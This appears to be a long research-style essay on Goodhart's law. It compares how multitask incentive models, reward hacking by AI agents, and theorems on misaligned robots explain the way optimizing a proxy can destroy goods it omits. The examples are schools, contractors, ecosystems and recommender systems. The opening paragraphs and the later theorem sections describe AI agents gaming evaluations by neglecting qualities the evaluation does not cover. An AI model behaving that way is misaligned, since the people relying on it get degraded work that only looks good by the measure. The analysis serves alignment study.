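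The model also applies to AI agents. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) model an AI agent that divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of its output, only some of which the evaluation covers. Each quality depends only on the effort put into it, with diminishing returns. The agent gives weight to both what its designer wants and the evaluation. Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts less effort into the uncovered qualities than the designer would choose.

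Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, the level of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the agent gives the one the proxy doesn't cover half the weight of the other. The agent then spends 80% of its effort on the covered quality and 20% on the uncovered one, whereas the designer would split the effort evenly. The example assumes a fixed budget and separate production, which guarantee that spending more effort on one quality leaves less for the other.

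Wang and Huang acknowledge that reasoning effort may improve accuracy and coherence at once, in which case an uncovered quality can "free-ride" on a covered one. They argue that this reduces the under-investment without eliminating it, as long as some uncovered quality is imperfectly correlated with all the covered ones. The teacher example is consistent with this, but it also shows that optimization can fall short of the ideal without making things worse. With k = −0.5, the best bonus yields six units of curiosity, which is less than the seven the board would get if it could reward both goods but more than the five it had before. How far training an AI system preserves such links between qualities is an empirical question.

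### When the best bonus is no bonus

The best-known result in the 1991 paper concerns rival tasks. Contracts for remodelling a home seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Contracts for commercial buildings often do include one. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, whereas a homeowner has no good measure of courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. They prove that the best straight-line contract for the homeowner is a fixed fee under these conditions:

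- The contractor's cost depends only on the total attention given to the job, so an hour spent on punctuality and an hour spent on detail are equally tiring.
- The contractor is willing to work some positive number of hours without any incentive.
- Both activities are valuable, and the job is worth nothing if the unmeasured one gets no attention, however punctual the contractor is.
- The only signal the fee can depend on reflects punctuality alone.

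The third condition makes the *unmeasured* activity essential. The proof doesn't require punctuality to be essential too.

If the homeowner offers even a tiny bonus for punctuality, an hour spent on punctuality earns something and an hour spent on detail earns nothing, though both take the same effort. The contractor therefore spends every hour on punctuality, and the job becomes worthless. A penalty for punctuality is also a mistake, because the contractor then spends no time on punctuality and works fewer hours in total. With a fixed fee, the contractor doesn't care how the hours are divided and is willing to follow the homeowner's wishes. The argument holds even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

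The result is sensitive to the first condition. In the teacher's cost function, k = 1 gives C = ½(t₁ + t₂ − 10)², which depends only on total effort. At k = 0.5, effort on one task still raises the marginal cost of the other, but by less. Suppose the board's benefit is 2√(t₁t₂), so that skill is worth nothing without curiosity. At the starting point of five units each, B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and the numerator of the pay formula is 0.5, so a small bonus for scores still helps even though curiosity, the unmeasured good, is essential.

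The fixed-fee result depends on a strong form of preference complementarity and on complete rivalry in production. Critics of test-based pay who rely on it have to defend both assumptions. Supporters who believe that good reading lessons make children curious can grant that curiosity is essential and still reject the conclusion. Field studies of incentive pay provide evidence on which side is right about the classroom.

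If the principal has a poor measure of quality instead of none, Holmström shows that quantity and quality should get equal pay rates when the agent simply divides time between them and attention to quality is essential. Both rates must then be low, because a strong incentive on a noisy measure makes the agent's pay depend too much on luck. The principal can encourage quality either by paying for it directly or by paying less for quantity, so that the agent loses less in bonuses by spending time on quality.

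An employer can also change how the tasks relate by dividing them between workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom analyse a job made up of many small tasks that two workers can share. They find that one worker should take the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and the other should take the rest, with weak ones. In a school, one teacher might prepare pupils for tests while another, on a plain salary, takes the discussion classes, so that the two kinds of work no longer compete for each teacher's time. But the analysis treats all tasks as equal substitutes. If teaching a child to read also makes it easier to interest that child in books, splitting the work loses that advantage.

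MacDonald and Marx (2001), in *Adverse Specialization*, study activities that are substitutes for the agent and complements for the principal. The best contract makes the agent treat them as complements too by reserving large rewards for success in several activities at once. The principal's preferences affect the agent's behaviour only if a contract reflects them, and this contract works only if the principal can tell whether each activity succeeded.

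### When the goal outruns the proxy

The multitask model shows that optimizing a proxy can raise or lower an unmeasured good. In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Armstrong makes a more general point by separating two claims that people call Goodhart's law. The first is that optimizing a proxy raises the true goal less than optimizing the goal itself would, which is true by definition. The second is that under strong optimization the goal rises more and more slowly and eventually falls, which is false for many pairs of proxy and goal.

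His construction starts with a proxy P and a goal G that agree in familiar conditions but diverge when someone optimizes P hard. It then defines another goal, 2P − G, which also agrees with P in familiar conditions. When G rises more slowly than P, the new goal rises faster than P. When G falls as P rises, the new goal rises more than twice as fast as P.

Early agreement between a proxy and a goal doesn't show which way they will diverge. For example, in the school with rival goods, let G be the geometric mean of skills and curiosity, and rescale the test score so that it starts at 5 and at first rises as fast as G. After one extra unit of skill, the proxy is at 5.25, G is at 5.20 and the mirrored goal is at 5.30, so an observer could hardly tell them apart. When skill reaches 12, the proxy is at 6.75, G has dropped to 4.24 and the mirrored goal has climbed to 9.26.

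Armstrong concludes that anyone who expects harm must know something specific about the pair. He thinks there probably is something specific about human values, and mentions their fragility as a candidate.

Nobody holds the mirrored goal, so he also looks for natural examples. Someone who cares about average wellbeing might optimize the wellbeing of the worst-off person. The average can't be lower than the minimum, so if the minimum grows without limit, the average must too. But while resources are limited, the average can fall a long way. Suppose two people share 11 units of resources, and the first gets 0.1 units of wellbeing from each unit while the second gets 1. An equal split gives an average of about 3. Maximizing the minimum gives ten units to the first person and one to the second, which lowers the average to 1.

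Another of his examples uses the logarithm of the goal as the proxy. The goal then grows faster than the proxy, but one commenter notes that optimizing either would lead to the same actions if outcomes are certain.

### Why a familiar correlation is weak evidence

Several commenters object that the mirrored goal cheats because its definition contains the proxy. One of them generalizes the objection, arguing that a powerful optimizer usually pushes the world far outside familiar conditions. A correlation in familiar conditions is not in itself a "good reason" to expect one elsewhere, so by default the correlation breaks and the goal drifts back towards its average. This is close to Goodhart's own formulation, quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), that an observed regularity tends to collapse when someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control.

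On this account, only past correlation links human flourishing to gross domestic product (GDP). By contrast, "twice GDP minus flourishing" is linked to GDP by definition. Physics links an object's mass to its number of protons and neutrons over a huge range of conditions, although an optimizer powerful enough to make a black hole could break that link.

The reply is convincing as a warning about evidence, but it shows less about harm. A broken correlation means only that the proxy no longer raises the goal. For the goal to fall, it must have started above the level it drifts back to. This is plausible for human flourishing, because most ways of arranging the world contain no people, but less obvious for a school whose pupils were never very curious. Even so, the optimist needs more than a record of scores and curiosity rising together. There must also be a mechanism that would keep producing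 both under much stronger pressure. Marshall's sheep breeders had such a mechanism, because the same sheep produced wool and meat, but they still changed the proportions when prices made it worthwhile.

Statistical versions of Goodhart's law make the disagreement more precise. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy and model optimization as selecting the options whose proxy exceeds a threshold. They call one case benign, in which the goal and the discrepancy are jointly normal and the goal varies more. The expected goal then rises in proportion to the threshold, even though the goal's correlation with the proxy among the selected options goes to zero. The goal can exceed the proxy if its covariance with the discrepancy is negative enough.

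That condition has a simple meaning in terms of m and q. Let the goal be m + q and the proxy m, so that the discrepancy is −q. Their coefficient then becomes

1 + Cov(m, q)/Var(m).

The fraction is the slope of a regression of q on m across the available options, so this is again the chain-rule formula, with both weights equal to 1. The goal rises faster than the proxy exactly when options with more of the measured good also tend to have more of the unmeasured one. If m has a variance of 2, the goal rises by 1.25 for each unit increase in the proxy when the covariance of m and q is 0.5, and by 0.75 when it is −0.5.

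However, assuming normal distributions rules out the problem the commenter raised, because the slope is then the same for extreme options as for ordinary ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimization remains useful when the goal has the heavier tail, and can become useless or harmful as the tail of the error gets heavier. In one example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large discrepancies are common and tend to occur where the goal is low, and the expected goal falls towards zero as selection gets stricter. Ordinary cases are a poor guide to which situation applies, since they include few observations from the tails.

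## What happens when both kinds of complementarity are present

The formula dU/dm = U_m + U_q · (dq/dm) supports a third view, that neither kind of complementarity alone determines how a proxy affects people. The unmeasured good enters only through the last term, the product of a weight U_q, set by preferences, and a response rate dq/dm, set by production. Even a very large weight on curiosity does no harm in a school where the response rate is zero, and a strongly negative response rate does little harm if parents hardly care about curiosity.

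The elasticity of substitution, σ, governs how the weights change as the proportion between the goods changes, but it isn't itself one of the factors. In their model of AI agents, Wang and Huang prove their results for fixed weights. They then handle curved preferences by replacing each weight with the slope of the designer's objective at the point where the agent ends up, so the results hold near that point. How much σ matters therefore depends on how far an optimizer shifts the proportion between the goods, which is a fact about production.

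### The four combinations

Optimizing a proxy does the most harm when people value two goods jointly but the goods compete in production, like punctuality and workmanship in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of home remodelling. True value tends to peak early in the optimization, and the remedy is to weaken the incentive or find some way to reward the neglected good.

When rival goods replace each other easily, total value can rise while one of them disappears. With perfect substitutes and a constant response rate, either every step helps or every step harms. The school then needs to know the rate at which parents would trade curiosity for skills. If a unit of curiosity is worth half a unit of skill, a programme can destroy almost two units of curiosity for each unit of skill it adds and still leave families better off.

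A supporter of test-based pay may believe that curiosity is essential and that reading lessons produce it. On this view, reading and curiosity are jointly valued and jointly produced, so true value rises with the scores. The belief that curiosity is essential is then a reason to want more reading lessons.

Marshall's wheat and straw illustrate the remaining combination, in which one process yields both goods and the unmeasured good is easy to replace. A buyer who runs short of straw can often use something else, so leaving straw out of the farmer's accounts does little harm.

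### One set of scores, three kinds of production

In the table below, a school has raised skill from 5 to 12. True value started at 5, in the same units as the earlier tables. The columns differ only in what happened to curiosity.

In the rival column, each unit of skill costs half a unit of curiosity, as in the earlier example, so 1.5 units are left. In the joint column, each unit of skill adds half a unit of curiosity:

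q = 5 + 0.5(m − 5),

which gives 8.5 units at the end. In the last column, the school follows the joint path until skill reaches 8 and curiosity reaches 6.5. The link then breaks, and each further unit of skill costs 1.5 units of curiosity. Perhaps reading lessons fed curiosity until the timetable was full, and after that the school could raise scores only by replacing free reading with drill. At m = 12, half a unit of curiosity is left.

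| σ | Rival production | Joint production | Link breaks at m = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| ½ | 2.7 | 9.95 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 10.1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 10.2 | 4.35 |
| infinite | 6.75 | 10.25 | 6.25 |

Preferences matter much more under rivalry than under joint production. Under rivalry, the same 12 units of skill and 1.5 units of curiosity are worth four and a half times as much to parents who see the goods as perfect substitutes as to parents who want them in fixed proportions. Under joint production, the difference is about a fifth. Two people who disagree completely about whether curiosity is essential can therefore both welcome the joint programme, but they would have to settle their disagreement before judging the rival one.

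This is because σ matters only when the goods are out of balance. With equal amounts of each, all five functions give the same value. Hoel and Sterner (2006) obtain the same result in *Discounting and Relative Prices*, where a model with both consumption and environmental quality reduces to the ordinary one-good model if the two grow in proportion.

A broken link does the most damage to goods that people value jointly. The school in the last column ends up with one less unit of curiosity than the school in the rival column. This lowers true value by 7% if the goods are perfect substitutes, and by 64% if σ is ½.

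When the goods are perfect substitutes, true value still rises overall, from 5 to 6.25, but it had reached 7.25 when the link broke. The proxy failed after that, because the school gave up 1.5 units of curiosity for each unit of skill, a net loss even for parents who would trade the goods one for one. An evaluator who compared only the first and last years would report a success and miss the decline.

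An evaluation that ended at m = 8 would be even more misleading. True value at that point is between 6.5 and 7.25 for every σ in the table, so parents would be pleased whatever their tastes, and scores and curiosity would have risen together in the data.

The link can break without any change in the underlying technology. A comment on the online post *Constructing Goodhart* describes a case where the possible outcomes fill a circle, true value is x + y, and the proxy is x. Over most of the circle, raising x increases true value until the optimizer reaches the edge. Suppose the circle has a radius of 1 and the optimizer starts at the centre, gaining half a unit of y with each unit of x. The two goods rise together only because there are spare resources for both, and true value climbs from 0 to 1.34 at the edge. There, the only way to get more x is to give up y, so the response rate drops from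 +½ to −2. By the time x reaches its maximum, true value has fallen to 1.

### When one good grows and the other shrinks

National income raises the same question over decades. Gross domestic product leaves out most of what people get from forests, wildlife and clean air, and incomes have grown while many of these have declined. For a CES function, true value in the units of the table grows at the rate

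(1 − s) · g_m + s · g_q,

where g_m and g_q are the growth rates of the two goods. The share s is the part of total value that belongs to the unmeasured good when one values each unit at what people would give up for one more. This is the chain rule again, in percentages.

Hoel and Sterner use such a function to study how economists should value future environmental damage. The value of a unit of environmental quality, in terms of consumption, rises at the rate

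(1/σ) · (g_m − g_q).

Preferences determine the first factor and technology the second. If consumption grows by 2.5% a year while environmental quality stays constant, and σ is ½, the value of a unit of environmental quality rises by 5% a year. In a simulation of this case, the environment's share of total value starts at 10% and reaches 50% after 90 years and 90% after 180 years.

If environmental quality shrinks steadily while consumption grows steadily, the long-run direction of well-being depends on σ. When σ is below 1, the share s approaches 100%, so well-being must eventually fall however fast consumption grows. When σ is above 1, s approaches zero and well-being eventually rises. This is the clearest case for treating preference complementarity as decisive, but it depends on fixing the production side in advance. If environmental quality doesn't shrink, well-being rises for every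 σ.

Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2025) estimate both factors in *Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay*. They infer a σ of about 1.7 from 735 pairs of average income and average willingness to pay for ecosystem services, collected from 396 survey studies. Between 1993 and 2016, their index of ecosystem services fell by 1.01% a year while GDP per head rose by 1.82% a year. Together these figures imply that the relative value of ecosystem services rises by about 1.7% a year.

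How fast the relative value of an ecosystem service rises depends on both how hard the service is to replace and how its supply changes. In Drupp and colleagues' central estimates, forest services are somewhat harder to replace than ecosystem services in general, though the difference is well within the margin of error. Yet their relative value rises more slowly, by 1.27% a year, because forest area has shrunk by only 0.11% a year.

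At the overall growth rates, well-being rises as long as ecosystem services make up less than about 64% of total value. With σ at 1.7, their share falls over time, so if it starts below that limit, it stays below and well-being keeps rising. If σ is instead ½ and the share starts at 10%, well-being rises for about a century and then falls. The calculation takes both trends as given and doesn't show that GDP growth caused the decline in ecosystem services, so the ratio of the two rates doesn't measure how ecosystem services respond to GDP growth.

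### When joint value calls for stronger incentives

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's pay formula, if risk doesn't matter, the best bonus for a unit of skill equals what the unit is worth to the school board plus the worth of the change in curiosity that comes with it. People who believe an unmeasured good is essential usually conclude that incentives for the measured one should be weak, but the formula supports this only when the goods are rivals, because only then does an increase in skill reduce curiosity.

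Take the teacher from the earlier example, whose response rate is −0.5 with rival tasks and +0.5 with complementary ones. When a unit of either good is worth 1 to the board, the best rates are 0.5 and 1.5. Now suppose that curiosity is scarce, so that at the optimum one more unit of it is worth 3 while a unit of skill is still worth 1. The best rates become:

- 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5 with rival tasks
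- 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 with complementary tasks

Scarcity lowers the bonus the board should pay for scores to zero when the tasks are rival, and raises it to two and a half times what a unit of skill is worth in itself when they are complementary. The bonus is higher in the complementary case because it is the board's only means of getting more curiosity. Compared with a rate of 1.5, the higher rate raises skill from 7 units to 8.3 and curiosity from 6 to 6.7.

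So a board that regards curiosity as irreplaceable may have good reason to push test scores harder than a board that regards it as a pleasant extra. But while a low σ makes scarce curiosity more valuable, it also makes plentiful skill less valuable. If pupils have eight units of skill and one of curiosity, and the response rate is 0.5, one more unit of skill raises true value by 0.75 when the goods are perfect substitutes, by 0.85 when σ is 1, and by only 0.5 under fixed proportions, where all the gain comes from the added curiosity. Whether joint value strengthens the case for a bonus depends on how scarce the unmeasured good is and how much of it each unit of the measured good brings.

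A principal also needs to know the agent's costs to choose the best performance measure. Schnedler (2008), in *When Is It Foolish to Reward for A While Benefiting from B?*, finds that the best measure leans towards tasks that are easy for the agent, rather than weighting tasks only by their importance to the principal.

A model in Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2009), in *Gaming and Strategic Ambiguity in Incentive Provision*, turns the contest between preferences and costs into a comparison of two numbers. The agent divides effort between two tasks, and the principal's benefit is

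(smaller effort) + (1/δ) · (larger effort).

If δ is 1, the principal doesn't care how the agent divides effort between the two tasks. The larger δ is, the less the principal gains from extra effort on the task that already gets more. The agent's cost depends on a weighted total of the two efforts, in which a unit of effort on the less congenial task counts λ times as much as a unit on the other. Equal effort is best for the two parties together when δ exceeds λ, and effort on only the more congenial task is best when λ exceeds δ. For example, if the less congenial task is twice as tiring (λ = 2), equal effort is best when δ is 3 but not when it is 1.5.

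In this model the principal can measure both tasks but doesn't know which one the agent prefers. Ederer and colleagues show that it can help to keep the agent uncertain about which task will be rewarded. A school might announce that the bonus will depend on either a reading test or an assessment of independent projects, and choose between them at random. A teacher who dislikes risk then prepares pupils for both. The incentive to do so is stronger if the school waits for the results and pays on whichever measure costs it less, because extra work on the neglected task is then more likely to affect the bonus.

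The uncertainty also exposes the teacher to more risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that, in three limiting cases, a random scheme beats every scheme with fixed rates once the tasks are complementary enough for the principal. One of these cases is a teacher with only a very slight preference between the tasks. In MacDonald and Marx's contract, likewise, more of the reward should depend on joint success the more complementary the activities are for the principal. A school that can't assess curiosity at all can't use either remedy.

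### When "the first is dangerous and the second is safe" holds

The two previous cases suggest that preference complementarity is dangerous and production complementarity is safe. The second claim holds if the response rate stays at or above zero over the whole range that the optimizer covers, because true value then never falls, whatever σ is. A positive response rate in the first few years doesn't establish that it will stay there, as the broken link shows. Nor does a finding that work on skills makes work on curiosity cheaper, because a school with a fixed budget that cares only about scores may still cut work on curiosity.

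The claim about danger holds only if the response rate is negative and there is enough optimization to carry the school past the peak of true value. When rivalry is weak, that peak can be far from the starting point. Suppose each unit of skill gained lowers curiosity by only a twentieth of a unit, and σ is ½. As skill rises from 5 to 12, true value rises from 5 to 6.7, and it keeps rising until skill reaches about 19. Someone who knows only that the goods are jointly valued would expect harm throughout this range.

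Joint value can even reduce the loss if the optimizer gives the unmeasured good some weight. Suppose a school has ten units of effort, each of which yields one unit of either skill or curiosity. Parents value the two goods equally, but the school gives curiosity half the weight it gives skill. The school has the same σ as the parents, so it produces skill and curiosity in the ratio 2^σ to 1. If σ is 2, it produces eight units of skill and two of curiosity, and true value is 10% below the best possible. If σ is ½, it produces 5.9 and 4.1, and the loss is only 3%, because a school that sees the goods as stronger complements produces a more even mix. A school that gave curiosity no weight would produce none in either case.

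A small positive response rate avoids proxy failure but does little good. If each unit of skill brings a twentieth of a unit of curiosity, raising skill from 5 to 12 raises curiosity from 5 to 5.35. Scores rise by 140%. True value rises by 74% for parents who see the goods as perfect substitutes, by 48% if σ is ½, and by 7% under fixed proportions. Suppose the programme also harms families as much as losing one unit of each good would. With perfect substitutes, true value is still 7.7, well above the original 5. Under fixed proportions, it is 4.35, so families are worse off than before the programme, even though it never reduced curiosity.

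## Which kind of complementarity the theorems on omitted values assume

*Value is Fragile* argues from examples that an optimizer will ruin whatever its goals leave out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of this claim. In its theorems, the harm comes mostly from what it takes to produce the goods rather than from how people value them. The theorems assume that producing more of one good limits how much of the others can be produced, and they can hold even if people regard the goods as perfect substitutes.

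### A robot with an incomplete list

In the model, a human cares about L attributes of the world, and a robot changes the world on the human's behalf. True value U rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. The human can't describe all L attributes, so the robot gets a proxy that depends on only some of them. The robot may take any path through the feasible states, as long as the proxy ends up as high as possible.

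The robot faces two constraints. A continuous function C measures how heavily a state of the world draws on the available resources, and a state is feasible only if C is zero or less. C strictly increases in every attribute, so raising any attribute uses more resources. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

Theorem 1 is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lower bound in that state. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a school that optimizes only test scores has settled into a state where curiosity is above its lower bound.

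1. Lower curiosity slightly. The proxy stays the same, because it ignores curiosity.
2. C strictly increases in curiosity, so the cut frees some resources.
3. C is continuous, so these resources are enough for some small increase in skill.
4. Skill counts towards the proxy, so the proxy rises. The school could therefore have done better and wouldn't have settled on the original state.

The proof depends on the claim that cutting curiosity frees resources, and it doesn't use true value. As Neth notes, the theorem doesn't require people to want more of each attribute, so it would also hold for a school where parents wanted their children to be less curious.

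### When cutting the omitted good saves nothing

Suppose the school has ten hours of teaching time, and each unit of curiosity takes one hour to foster. The remaining hours go to skills, and curious pupils learn faster, so each of these hours yields 1 + 0.2q units of skill:

m = (10 − q)(1 + 0.2q).

The school produces ten units of skill with no curiosity and 11.25, its maximum, with 2.5 units of curiosity. Cutting curiosity to zero would free 2.5 hours, but the pupils would learn so much more slowly that skill would fall. A school that cares only about scores therefore keeps 2.5 units of curiosity, and the conclusion of Theorem 1 is false.

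The proof fails because C no longer increases in curiosity everywhere. Ten units of skill take ten hours if the pupils have no curiosity, but 9.3 hours if they have one unit of curiosity, including the hour spent developing it. Lowering curiosity from one unit to zero therefore increases the total time needed.

This link stops curiosity from falling below a minimum but doesn't prevent every decline. If the school starts with ten units of skill and five of curiosity, it still cuts curiosity to 2.5, and the geometric mean of the two goods falls from 7.1 to 5.3.

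If the link is weaker, the school drops curiosity. Suppose each hour yields only 1 + 0.05q units of skill. Curiosity still reduces the time needed for each unit of skill, but spending an hour on the first unit of curiosity lowers total skill from 10 to 9.45. C now increases in both goods over the whole feasible range, as the theorem requires. The assumption on C therefore allows an omitted good to reduce the resources needed for a measured one, provided that the saving is smaller than the resources the omitted good itself requires. It excludes larger savings, which are the cases where production complementarity would stop an optimizer from discarding the good.

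The assumption also excludes joint products like Marshall's wheat and straw. If growing wheat produces straw without using extra resources, burning the straw frees no resources for growing more wheat. A farmer who cares only about wheat then has no reason to destroy the straw or to look after it.

### How bad the final state is

Theorem 1 doesn't show that anyone ends up worse off. In Neth's example, two goods compete for five units of resources, and a unit of the measured good is worth twice as much as a unit of the omitted one, so driving the omitted good to its minimum is best for everyone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 identifies when optimization must eventually do harm.

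The theorem requires that, if the lower bounds are ignored, the set of all states with C ≤ 0 and true value of at least u is compact for every u. Compact here means that the set includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Nobody can then keep trading one attribute for another forever without running out of resources or falling below u.

If the condition holds, then for any proxy that omits an attribute and any level u, optimizing the proxy leaves true value at or below u when the lower bound of some omitted attribute is low enough. If the condition fails, a robot can increase some incomplete proxy as far as possible while true value keeps returning to at least some fixed level.

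The proof that compactness leads to harm uses the same step as the proof of Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that the proxy reaches a maximum among the states worth at least u. From a state where it does, the robot can cut an omitted attribute and spend the freed resources on a measured one. This raises the proxy above its value in any state worth at least u, so the robot must end up in a state worth less than u.

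Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell trace compactness to two possible causes, diminishing returns in what people value and rising costs. They combine the two in the *sensitivity* of an attribute, which is its marginal value divided by its marginal cost. For two goods, the response rate is −C_m/C_q once the robot has used all its resources, so the earlier condition for falling true value becomes

U_m/C_m < U_q/C_q.

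The robot does harm once the measured good yields less value per unit of resources than the omitted one.

### Proxy failure among perfect substitutes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example shows that it is enough for each further unit of one attribute to require giving up more of the others. The designer of a content recommendation system cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, so a unit of one can replace a unit of any other. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the sum of the four attributes' squares can't exceed 100. The proxy counts only ad revenue and engagement quality.

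Suppose the two measured attributes start at 2 each, and the two omitted ones, diversity and well-being, start at 6 each. The system raises the measured pair equally and, once resources run out, cuts the omitted pair equally.

| Stage | Each measured attribute | Each omitted attribute | Omitted units lost per measured unit gained | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 0 | 16 |
| Resources run out | 3.7 | 6 | 0.6 | 19.5 |
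| Peak | 5 | 5 | 1 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | no limit | 14.1 |

The designer would trade the attributes one for one at any level. True value falls only because each further unit of revenue or engagement removes more diversity and well-being than the last. If the limit instead capped the sum of the attributes at 20, the system would end with ten units of each measured attribute and none of the others. That state would be worth 20, the most any feasible state could be worth.

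The example has to use zero as the lower bound, because squares grow again below zero and C therefore increases in every attribute only while all of them are positive. As a result, true value ends at 14.1 in the example instead of falling without limit, as it does in the theorem.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Proposition 1 gives general conditions that guarantee compactness:

- U and C are each a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute.
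- The sensitivity of an attribute never rises as the attribute increases, and eventually approaches zero.
- The marginal cost of every attribute stays above some fixed positive number.

When U is a sum of separate terms, having more of one attribute never changes the marginal utility of another, so the attributes are not complements in the sense of Edgeworth and Pareto. Even perfect substitutes can meet all the conditions if costs rise quickly enough. For example, U = m + q meets them when C = m + 2^m + q + 2^q − 20.

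The proposition doesn't exclude poor substitutes either. A CES function with σ = ½ ranks positive amounts of two goods in the same order as −1/m − 1/q, which is also a sum of separate terms. Curved preferences can produce compactness even when the goods trade off at a constant rate. Suppose they trade one for one, with m + q ≤ 10, and true value is −2^(−m) − 2^(−q). Each further unit moved from the omitted good to the measured one then loses twice as much value from the omitted good as the last, while the gain from the measured good shrinks towards zero.

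The conditions on production are much stricter. Because C is a sum of separate terms, producing more of one attribute never reduces the resources another requires. The lower bound on marginal cost means each unit cut from an omitted attribute frees at least a fixed amount of resources, however little of the attribute is left. Every version of the harmful result requires rivalry in production, whereas low substitutability is only one of two ways to get it.

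One of the remedies in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper confirms this. The robot has to hold every omitted attribute at its starting level, so the response rate is zero. If the proxy also assigns the measured attributes the same value the human would when the omitted ones are at those levels, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value. This requires no assumption about substitutability. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot leave a large and unknown set of attributes alone.

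Another remedy is for the human to give the robot a proxy made up of the attributes with the highest sensitivity, and to replace it as the ranking changes. If the robot doesn't waste resources, each proxy raises true value for at least a short distance. In the content example, revenue and engagement are the most sensitive attributes at the start, and the human would have to change the proxy when all four attributes reach 5. Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute and its effect on true value, and people who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

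### What Neth puts in place of compactness

Neth considers compactness both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it guarantees harm only if the omitted attributes can fall far enough. In the earlier example, true value is m + q and the limit is 2^m + 2^q ≤ 20. The example satisfies compactness, but optimizing m leaves people slightly better off if they start with two units of each good.

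The result depends on q's lower bound of zero. If q could fall to about −0.26, the same starting point would lead to a loss. For true value to fall to −100, q would have to fall to about −104. The theorem's guarantee of arbitrarily bad outcomes therefore assumes that the omitted goods can themselves become arbitrarily bad. That assumption may suit suffering or pollution, but it is harder to apply to curiosity.

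Compactness is too strong a condition because it excludes every true value function that has a lower bound. If value can't fall below some u, then every feasible state is worth at least u. When the attributes have no lower bounds, the set of these states extends to infinity, so it isn't compact. Neth passes the sum m + q through an S-shaped function that squeezes all values between 0 and 1. The ranking of outcomes stays the same, and optimizing m from a start of three units of each attribute still makes things worse, but compactness no longer holds. The condition therefore depends on the scale chosen for utility, which is also the defect of the Edgeworth–Pareto definition of complementarity.

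Neth's replacement argument separates production from badness. Optimizing the proxy drives every omitted attribute to its minimum, and it is bad for all of them to be at their minimum. Theorem 1 supports the claim about where the attributes end up. Neth offers two conditions that would support the claim that this is bad:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state with the highest possible true value, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum.
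- *Actual Balance*: some omitted attribute is above its minimum at the start, and every feasible state where it is at its minimum is worse than the start.

Under Minimal Balance, the state that maximizes the proxy is worse than the best state. Under Actual Balance, it is also worse than doing nothing. Neither condition depends on the scale of utility, because Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best and Actual Balance depends only on how states are ranked.

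Both conditions use preferences to compare states, but only feasible ones, so neither is about preferences alone. The table applies Actual Balance to Neth's example, varying σ and the resource limit, which is 20 in the original. Values are in the same units as in the earlier tables, so starting with two units of each good is worth 2 and starting with three of each is worth 3.

| Resource limit | σ | Best outcome without q | Holds from two units of each? | Holds from three units of each? |
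|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | infinite | 2.12 | no | yes |
| 20 | 2 | 1.06 | yes | yes |
| 100 | infinite | 3.31 | no | no |
| 100 | 2 | 1.66 | yes | yes |
| either | 1 or less | 0 | yes | yes |

With perfect substitutes, more resources can turn a harmful policy into a beneficial one, because the optimizer can produce enough of the measured good to make up for the loss. If the goods are slightly less than perfect substitutes, the policy is harmful again. With a limit of 20 and two units of each good, Actual Balance holds whenever σ is below about 12.5.

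When σ is 1 or less, any outcome without q is worth nothing. Actual Balance then holds from every starting point that has some of both goods, whatever the resources. In a rigorous argument, the fragility of value can therefore establish that losing an omitted good completely would be terrible, but it can't establish that an optimizer will cause the loss. For example, in the school where curious pupils learn faster, Actual Balance holds for parents with a σ of 1, but a school that cares only about scores stops cutting curiosity at 2.5 units.

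Neth defends Minimal Balance by comparing attributes to parties who bargain over fixed resources. The proxy represents only some of the parties, and a good settlement would hardly leave all the others with nothing. The comparison is persuasive for goods that compete for resources. If producing one party's share also produces another's, as growing wheat also produces straw, the parties have less to bargain over.

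### Proxies that count everything

Including every attribute in the proxy wouldn't remove the danger. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies *tradeoff proxies*, which rise with every attribute people care about but may exchange one attribute for another at the wrong rate.

The result concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. It assumes that the feasible set is bounded. For any level of true value η below the best attainable, some tradeoff proxy is certain to bring expected true value down to η or lower under unlimited optimization if and only if the frontier contains a point worth η or less.

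For one half of the proof, a proxy that rises with every attribute can't reach its maximum away from the frontier, because some attribute could still be increased without lowering the others. For the other half, Cross and colleagues prove that any point on the frontier is the unique maximum of some such proxy. They construct a surface that touches the feasible set only at that point, then define a proxy that is constant on the surface and rises with every attribute.

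In their example, an AI agent runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. It can buy cheap ingredients and serve more meals, or buy better ones and serve fewer. One end of the frontier has the most meals and no satisfaction, and at least one proxy that rewards satisfaction is still maximized there.

A simple proxy of this kind is m + q, which gives skill and curiosity the same weight. In the school with rival goods, where q = 7.5 − 0.5m, each extra unit of skill adds 1 to the proxy and the lost curiosity subtracts 0.5, so the school continues until it has 15 units of skill and no curiosity. If parents' σ is 1 or less, true value falls from 5 to 0, even though the proxy includes curiosity.

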